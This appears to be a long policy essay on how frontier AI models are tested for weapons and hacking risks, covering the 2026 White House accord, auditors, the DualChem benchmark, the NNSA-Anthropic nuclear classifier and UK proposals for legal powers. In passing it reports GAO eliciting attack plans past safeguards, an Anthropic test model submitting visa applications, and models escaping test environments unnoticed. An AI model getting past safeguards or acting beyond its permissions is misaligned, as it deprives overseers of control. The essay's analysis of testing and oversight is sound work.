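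There is a reasonable case for giving auditors the power only to advise. An auditor with a veto would be a private regulator, and clients would fight every adverse finding. One that only advises can be frank. Its advice might still matter after an accident, because a company that had ignored a specific written warning would be in a much worse position in court. This only works if the warning comes to light, so rules on who can see the auditor's report matter almost as much as the licence.

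Auditors could pay closer to market wages than a government office, and a good auditor could apply what it learned about one company's filters when testing another's. The government would then need only enough experts to supervise a few auditors, which is a smaller job than testing every model. It would still need officials who can tell a sound uplift study from a bad one, because without that skill they couldn't judge the auditors.

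The plan has made little progress. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that Obernolte and Trahan had not yet introduced the bill, and that a provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" the bill's chances in that Congress.

### The September 2026 pact

Meanwhile, the companies agreed to hire auditors without a law requiring it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI) with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is two pages long and creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted four layers of control and in December agreed with the White House on dates for them.

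| What each company accepted in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
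| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that someone would oversee it. On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to be headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and it told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Three weeks later, ABC News reported that the administration had still not explained how it would monitor the accord.

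The December dates partly answer that question. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the results. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company's own board conducts the only formal compliance review on the timetable. The task force can call the companies back to the White House and embarrass any that fall behind, which may influence firms that want its goodwill, but neither the accord nor the December statement sets a penalty.

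The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not define the qualifications or independence required, or cover conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope, and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and a separate check on the quality of audits. Schellman sells accredited audits, so it would gain from such rules, but the history of accounting supports the argument. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and slightly more for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

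An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model. An accountant can confirm that a company ran its biology tests on schedule and recorded the failures without knowing whether the tests were any good. Desai notes that specialists in model behaviour and in auditing are both necessary, and that neither group is qualified to assess everything. Products that combine the two are beginning to appear. The American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC now offer a standard security audit together with technical tests of AI agents, repeated each quarter. The six signatories can choose whether to buy this sort of audit, a weapons evaluation or a check of their paperwork. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories were already doing some of what they promised, in some form.

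### DualChem, a private test for public use

Private firms can also build tests for the government to use. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers and public agencies, signed a research agreement with CAISI in February 2025. In October 2026 it published the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry, experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

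Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model learns to refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, and a chemist with good or bad intentions might ask any of them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their severity ratings often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered.

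Answering is sometimes right, since most people who ask about a chemical process have a legitimate reason. It is more worrying that Scale's researchers found no link between whether the models answered and the balance of risk and benefit. They had expected more refusals when a question had high risk and little benefit, and more answers in the opposite case. A safeguard that doesn't reflect this balance will inconvenience honest chemists and won't reliably stop people who intend harm.

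DualChem helps fill the gap in chemical evaluations. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores easier to trust but also means outsiders can't check them as easily. The set measures a model's chemical knowledge and whether the model will provide it, but doesn't measure uplift.

The project is evidence for a division of labour in which a company writes the tests and officials set the priorities. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could repeat the exercise in any field officials care about. The project is weaker evidence that private firms are fast, because the first benchmark took 20 months, by which time the models Scale could have tested at the start were long out of date. Scale's independence is also in question. Meta bought 49% of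 it in June 2025, so a company part-owned by one frontier developer now writes tests that the government may use on every developer's models. CAISI could manage that conflict by checking the questions itself, provided it has chemists qualified to do so.

### Objections and the industry's replies

The most direct evidence against relying on the companies comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Its staff reported in November 2026 that, despite their safeguards, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced feasible plans for conventional attacks, which involved no biological or chemical weapons. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it within hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

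ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the four developers told GAO they continually test and update their safeguards, have several layers of protection, and had made improvements since GAO did its work in the spring. These claims may well be true. GAO showed that the safeguards could fail, but it did not measure how often they do, and it did not test the later versions. However, the developers were also testing continually before the spring, and the public learned that the protections were inadequate only when outsiders tested them. The easiest way to find out whether the repairs worked is for outsiders to test again.

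Private testing also depends on employees who feel free to deliver bad news. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. Companies need some secrecy rules, because an employee could do damage by leaking the details of a model's safeguards, but those rules also let the developer decide what its staff may tell an outside evaluator. An auditor hired under the September accord has only the rights its client writes into the contract. A licensing law could give auditors the right to question employees in private and could protect the employees who answer.

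Companies also lack the classified information about attackers that Hersman and Nelson consider essential. The industry has responded by cooperating with the government. Anthropic tests for nuclear risks with the agency responsible for American warheads, and Scale let officials pick the subject of DualChem. OpenAI has gone further by asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, ABC News reports. This suits OpenAI, since a respected public office that tests by agreement would constrain it less than a regulator, and the office's findings can reassure customers. Still, a company that believes its own testing is enough would not usually make such a request.

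Cooperation works better for choosing a topic than for writing the test. An official can tell a company that chemical weapons deserve more attention without revealing why. But if the official is worried about one group's failed attempt at one production step, a useful test might have to include that step, and people without clearances cannot write or grade it.

The last difficulty is the government's own export rules. American law treats giving controlled information to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office. Testing an AI model for weapons risks can produce such information, and many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that a company must then wait for a licence while rivals go ahead, restrict the work to Americans and lose expertise, or risk criminal penalties.

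Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department controls information with both civilian and military uses, but requires no licence to share some biological technology with 43 mostly allied countries. The State Department controls military information more strictly. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents, so a British tester who reads a model's answer about a weaponised pathogen may need a licence. Both departments exempt information that is already public, but that helps little with confidential test results or when a model combines public facts into something new. A separate Commerce rule forbids Americans to help make biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule shouldn't cover honest testing, but worry that researchers can't be sure.

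OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without separate licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance, faster decisions, and an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government to inspect. They give no example of a company abandoning a test because of the licensing rules, and OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A government team of American citizens with security clearances would mostly avoid the problem, but it would have to do without foreign specialists. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the underlying controls. A developer whose public model gives controlled information to foreign users may be exporting it illegally, which is a good reason to test what information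 the model can provide before releasing it.

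## The case for testing inside the security agencies

A tester at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, can discuss a model's answer about a weapon with a cleared colleague without waiting for an export licence. The tester may also know who is trying to build that weapon and which step they keep failing at. If so, the tester can check whether the model would help them complete that step, which even a model with a mediocre chemistry score might do.

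The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons because American law treats a bomb design as secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person never saw a government document. A company whose model produced a correct design would hold information it had no right to keep, perhaps without knowing it.

Security agencies also have secure computers on which AI companies are willing to run their models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified military networks. Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. Both arrangements are for military or scientific work, not testing, but once a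 model runs inside a secure facility, a tester there can ask it secret questions that never reach the developer.

Finally, an agency can keep a dangerous result secret. Hersman and Nelson report that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a sealed container to a White House office building. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe and suggested suitable weather and targets for an attack. Officials could examine that evidence privately, but no responsible journal could have published it. Even a table of scores can help an attacker, because it shows which steps the model handles poorly and the attacker would have to learn elsewhere.

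### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump gave the security agencies the leading role in testing AI for hacking risks on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. His order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

| Body | Main tasks under the order |
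|---|---|
| NSA | Set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model"; help design the tests and the review |
| Treasury | Help design the tests and the review; lead a clearinghouse where government and industry find, check and fix software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security | Help design the tests and the review; issue security directives to civilian agencies; help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools |
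| Commerce, through its standards agency NIST | Advise on the design of the tests and the review |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order gave the NSA, Treasury and CISA 60 days to create a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary review for models that cross the threshold.

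Suppose a developer is training a model that finds software flaws unusually well. The developer can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners might be banks or power companies that need to repair their systems before the public release, which would normally come later. The developer can decline at any stage, because the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

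The length of the review and the list of advisers both changed before the order was signed. A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. BGR also reports that Commerce, CAISI's parent department, joined the list of advisers only in the final version. That version still doesn't require the NSA's director to consult Commerce about the threshold. CAISI may still matter in practice, because the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that the new assessments could build on the ones CAISI already does.

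Thirty days is a reasonable time for testing a model's hacking ability, since an evaluator can run many simulated break-ins at once. It would be too short for a trial like the eight-week one in Cambridge, so the government couldn't extend this review to biology just by adding biology to the order.

The trade publication Breaking Defense (2026) noted on the day the order was signed that it didn't explain how the NSA would define a covered model. The public has learned little since. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the review framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order calls for classified tests, but it doesn't require secrecy about the framework, which presumably covers matters such as how a company applies and what officials may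 do with its model.

### TRAINS, the taskforce behind CAISI's tests

For the other kinds of weapon, the main arrangement is an older taskforce with a civilian chair, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). CAISI set it up in November 2024 to bring in knowledge its small staff lacked. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Pentagon, including its AI office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

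CAISI chairs the taskforce and deals with the developers. The other members contribute specialists, equipment and money, and work with CAISI on new tests, risk assessments and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what it can be made to do. The announcement doesn't assign each type of weapon to an agency, but the membership suggests a split, with the laboratories strongest on nuclear matters, the health institutes on biology, and the NSA and CISA on hacking. Besides weapons scientists, the taskforce includes an applied research psychologist from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the head of the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Including a psychologist makes sense if the taskforce wants to measure how much a chatbot helps a novice.

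According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, developers sign written agreements that give CAISI access to their models before and after release and waive the usual terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards. CAISI reports its results to the developer in confidence, and TRAINS passes findings to the national-security agencies for their own work.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, which closed some of the gap in access that worried Egan and colleagues. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, which relays a NIST announcement. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and evaluators from several agencies take part through TRAINS. The total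 is respectable for a small office in about two years, but it covers everything CAISI tested and doesn't measure how often a weapons specialist from another agency changed the conclusion, which is the purpose of TRAINS.

The Pentagon's AI office, one of the founding members, has also become harder to follow. President Trump had it renamed in 2026. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the office to tell the public as much as it used to.

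### The nuclear classifier

CAISI's slides list cyber, chemical and biological abilities among its national-security evaluations, but not nuclear ones. The best-documented nuclear work has been directly between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It is the clearest case in which the government had the knowledge and a company had the model.

In Anthropic's account of the work, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They used what they learned to list signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company. Anthropic's engineers then used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.

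The NNSA had to protect its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they couldn't test the classifier on real chats that both had read. Anthropic instead used examples from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial questions, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Engineers then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

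In the preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful questions and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all questions correctly.

Since there were no false alarms, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all have been harmful questions that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful questions, so about 73% of the test questions were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were about 300 questions, only 80 or so were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 questions is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4%.

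Unlike that test set, real use includes hardly any questions about bombs. If ten in a million conversations were dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about nine of the dangerous ones and 10,000 innocent ones. The 96% accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many flagged users deserve suspicion.

Anthropic's experience after launch fits this. The company first ran the classifier on only a share of Claude's traffic, and found real conversations messier than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending dangerous questions without knowing that it was running. That is a modest but real success,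 since nobody had written those questions to suit the classifier. Nobody knows how often it misses dangerous conversations in ordinary use, because there is no full list of them to compare with.

The list matters more than the percentages to the argument about who should do the testing, because it let government specialists put secret knowledge to use at a private company without revealing the secrets. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the classifier is a safeguard and does not measure uplift. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's scores but leaves out what the year of red-teaming found about Claude's ability to help a bomb-maker. Outsiders benefit from a better filter but still have to trust the NNSA and Anthropic about how dangerous the model is.

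Closer partnerships between AI companies and the laboratories also create a security problem. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the laboratories attract AI companies because they have decades of scientific data and supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions. The weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the supporting research is not. A foreign spy who broke in to steal a company's model might also obtain information about nuclear work, or American officials might mistake the theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and respond far more severely. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for shared data and keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories.

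### Joint teams of cleared staff

The NNSA and Anthropic kept their information separate, except for a list that one passed to the other. Hersman and Nelson propose to partly end this separation through partnerships that combine the state's classified intelligence with the data of AI companies and other organisations, using "cross-cleared personnel to spot threats that no side can see alone".

Suppose an intelligence officer knows that a group failed to stabilise a certain chemical, and an employee of an AI company has seen three accounts ask about the same chemical. The officer can't name the chemical to the company, and the employee has no reason to single out three questions among millions. If they worked on the same team, they could make the connection in an afternoon. They could also write a test of whether a model helps stabilise the chemical, and run it on the next model before release.

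The team could also watch for a wider range of weapons. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives, and biological agents that don't spread between people. They suggest that someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They also think companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack the classified data to fulfil them. This last claim is a guess, and commercial pressure would explain the retreat at least as well.

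The proposal is a short opinion article that leaves hard problems unsolved, and Hersman and Nelson admit that it needs more innovation than anyone has attempted. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get an American clearance. A cleared employee might know why a model was dangerous but be forbidden to tell the engineers who could fix it. Users would also want to know when an intelligence officer may read their conversations. The NNSA's method avoided this privacy problem by using artificial questions, so it seems the better starting point where an agency can list what it knows. Joint teams would make more sense for fast-moving intelligence about particular groups, which goes out of date before anyone can declassify it.

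### The autumn task force and the missing agency

This case assumes that the security agencies have enough competent people and that someone competent directs them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force gives some reason to doubt this.

Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). None of the four runs a health agency or the Energy Department, which has weapons laboratories. Clayton was a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission before taking over intelligence earlier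 in 2026, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). That experience is good preparation for enforcing rules on companies but less useful for judging a claim about a virus.

The task force's charter gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold reports that it commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models. This was a sensible first step, because the task force has few scientists of its own. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about break-ins and techniques that defeat safeguards. Stan reports that the task force first considered the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that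 it did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Its leaders have many other duties. In November, Clayton was in line to run the White House cyber office as well, as interim head while the nominee awaited Senate confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the turnover came as AI-powered threats were mounting. The previous director, Sean Cairncross, had been due to run the task force's work on the September accord with Clayton. Months earlier, four officials and five industry representatives had told reporters they feared Cairncross lacked the expertise and urgency to lead on AI, according to Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort to wrangle hyper-advanced* (2026). The accounts are anonymous and may reflect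 rivalries, though the number of sources makes a private grudge less likely.

CISA's absence is easier to verify. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found it "nowhere to be seen" in the October announcement. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that it was still missing a month later, when experts warned that the task force could stumble in its dealings with infrastructure operators. CISA is the agency that normally deals with the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. If the NSA discovers that a model can break into a type of pump controller, someone still has to persuade several thousand water utilities to fix their pumps.

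CISA might also have had little to offer. The administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June that more than a thousand people had left, including experts in AI security. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said that CISA would usually explain to policymakers how threats were changing, but no longer had "the bench strength".

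The agency's acting head, Nick Andersen, disagreed, telling a conference that anyone could search the June order and see CISA "all over" it. He is right about the text, and NIST still lists CISA as a member of TRAINS, but a mention in an order doesn't replace the experts who left.

Defenders of the security agencies can fairly reply that the NSA's analysts and the laboratories' physicists grade the models, not the task force's leaders, and that they keep their knowledge whoever leads the task force. Thin staffing at CISA is a reason to rebuild the agency, but it doesn't mean that a company or a civilian office could do the classified work instead.

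### Results that outsiders cannot check

The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because secrecy would remain a problem even with excellent staff. When researchers at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the Cambridge trial, they traced part of the novices' apparent lack of skill to bad advice from the models. If an agency had classified that trial, officials might still believe that novices' lack of skill protects the public, and people with reason to doubt this could not have examined the evidence.

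The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the June order and objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can verify. The same standard should apply to a secret government verdict on a model. A developer that learns only that its model crossed a secret threshold can't tell whether the test was flawed, and rivals can't tell whether the agency treated everyone alike.

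Continued secrecy about the review framework has made such suspicions worse. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Federal agencies faced a lawsuit that month, which *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) connects with fears that the framework could conceal corruption and manipulation of AI models. These allegations are so far unproven, but secrecy also prevents the government from disproving them.

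Another difficulty is that the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. A model that finds unknown flaws helps it do both, and it might prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired so that it can exploit them. Under the order, access to a model should come with suitable limits on how the government uses it, but the order does not specify those limits.

Supporters of testing inside the security agencies reply that classified work can still be checked. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NNSA's list shows that specialists can produce a useful version of secret knowledge for people without clearances. Outside scientists with clearances can review the rest. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, examined the weapons laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium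 parts of warheads last, and the government released an unclassified summary. A similar panel could examine the NSA's tests and publish its opinion of the method without revealing the questions.

This reply works best for nuclear weapons, where the knowledge was already secret and most qualified critics have a clearance. It is much weaker in biology, where classification would exclude more expertise than it protects. Hacking falls in between, because an agency has good reason to hide a flaw until it is fixed, but much less reason to hide how it measured the model afterward.

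Even a well-staffed agency with cleared reviewers would need developers' consent to get access to their models. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order gives the NSA no way to obtain a model from a company that refuses.

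## The case for legal powers before expertise

British officials ran into the same problem in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that neither company would let UK AISI test its new models, and notes that this was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. UK AISI's staff can't test a model they don't have, however skilled they are. In 2024, a House of Commons committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get some models before release. According to Computer Weekly, developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to provide them.

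People who want legal powers before expertise argue that skilled staff achieve little if a company can keep them out or ignore them. A developer has good reason to show testers a model it expects to do well. Its incentive to withhold a model is strongest when the model worries it, or when it is late and a rival is about to launch. Voluntary access could therefore work for years and then fail for the model that most needs testing. The September reports don't show that either company was hiding a danger. A tight schedule could explain the refusals just as well, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

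Testers who need a company's invitation also have to accept its terms. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI tightly controls who may examine its unreleased models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Evaluators can publish some findings, such as those on potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict what they can say about the rest. In November the Labour MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public cannot check them.

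Even when testers get access to a model and find a problem, the company decides what to do about it. If UK AISI thinks a model's biology filters are too weak and the developer disagrees, the developer can launch the model anyway.

### Four separate powers

"Legal powers" can mean at least four things, and a country could adopt any of them without the others.

A power to obtain models and documents would deal with refusals like those in September, but it has to be specific to be useful, so someone at the regulator has to know what to ask for. A regulator worried about nerve agents, for example, would want the version without safeguards, the software tools that go with it and the developer's own chemistry results. If the law merely said "the model", the company could comply by handing over the public version, which refuses to answer questions about nerve agents.

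If a government can require tests, the developer no longer chooses whether to test, even if the developer or a licensed auditor still does the work. But the test is hard to define. If a law demanded "adequate" testing for biological risks, a company might claim that something like the ten-person Beam study was enough. If the law named a particular test, that test would soon be out of date, as happened to knowledge tests once models outscored virologists. Legislators usually solve this by letting a regulator set and revise the test, which again requires skilled staff.

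A duty to report incidents needs less expertise at the start, because the company describes what went wrong and officials can compare reports from several firms. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. However, a company can report only what it notices. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have cited revelations that OpenAI's staff may have failed for months to detect hundreds, and possibly "tens of thousands", of incidents in which models escaped test environments. A reporting duty would need to come with a duty to monitor, because it would have produced no reports of incidents that staff had not detected.

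The most drastic power is to delay or stop a release, and it depends on expertise. In September 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer trained in medicine and pharmacology, found the evidence incomplete and objected repeatedly, restarting the 60-day period each time. She was still holding up the application when news arrived from Europe that the drug caused severe birth defects. A less qualified reviewer might have missed the gaps in the evidence, and without the power to delay, Kelsey could not have kept the drug off the market.

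The table shows who held these powers over frontier models in December 2026.

| Power | United Kingdom | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model and documents | By agreement | By law, for models on the market | By agreement |
| Require tests | None | Developers of the most capable models must test them | None |
| Require incident reports | None for AI developers as such | By law, for serious incidents | None for AI developers as such |
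| Delay or stop a release | None specific to AI | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve launches | None specific to AI |

### The Commons report of November 2026

The most detailed British case for such powers came from a committee of MPs that Byrne chairs. It opened an inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to its announcement, it then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from UK AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It had planned to ask the companies whether they should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

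The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. It calls UK AISI's work "invaluable" but notes that the institute is not a regulator. The committee warns that as long as cooperation is voluntary, the institute cannot count on seeing a new model before launch or hearing about incidents, and no one has to act when its assessment differs from the company's.

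The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. Four match the powers above: no statutory right of access to models, no duty to produce safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It also found that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, that controls on training and internal use are insufficient, and that safeguards are too weak for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. Victims have inadequate means of redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection. The last gap is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

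Access to a model does not ensure that anyone verifies the developer's safety claims. Suppose UK AISI gets a model for two weeks and spends them testing its hacking abilities. The company's claim that the model is safe for biology would remain unchecked. A duty of independent verification would require someone other than the developer, such as a government tester or a licensed auditor, to examine the biology evidence before the company could rely on the claim.

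Defining acceptable risk may be the hardest of the ten. A regulator with the power to stop a release would often face the kind of inconclusive evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in 2025. Without a threshold, the regulator could justify stopping almost every model or almost none. The committee says that elected government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Experts can estimate the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic, but they have no special authority to say how large a chance the public should accept.

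The committee also wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British workplace law has worked in a similar way since 1974. Employers must protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and they have to work out how. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because Parliament doesn't have to write the tests. The technical argument comes later, when a regulator or court must decide whether the company did enough. The committee recognises that no single measure would be enough, so it would combine this duty with targeted laws, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

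It proposes a statutory regulator separate from UK AISI, with good reason. A company may tell UK AISI about a weakness in its filters because the institute can help fix it and can't fine anyone. If the same people could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation. British aviation has a similar division, with one body investigating accidents without assigning blame and another enforcing the rules.

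The separation has drawbacks. Two public bodies would compete for the same few specialists. The regulator would also need UK AISI's findings, and companies might become less open with both bodies once they realised that those findings could lead to a penalty. A law could limit this by barring the regulator from using information that a company volunteers, except where the danger is severe, though companies would then argue about what counts as severe.

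### The government's case for waiting

The British government wants to agree international principles on AI before it passes further national legislation. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek agreement on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He suggested that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). The planned agreement, called the Manchester Compact, is due at a summit in November 2027. Asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common principles should come first, and the government has set no timetable for a bill (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

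Ministers have not ruled out a law. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Lord Wood of Anfield told the House of Lords the same month that, for now, existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. This works reasonably well for a medical device or a lending tool, but less well for a general-purpose model that could help someone develop a pathogen, because a criminal may use it on a laptop that no regulator oversees.

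The best argument for waiting is that Britain has limited reach. The committee itself notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. Britain could ban the sale of a model at home, but an epidemic started abroad with the model's help would still cross the border. A developer might also skip the British market. Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, and Britain's market is much smaller. A law could also reduce the cooperation UK AISI gets now, if companies began to provide only what the law required.

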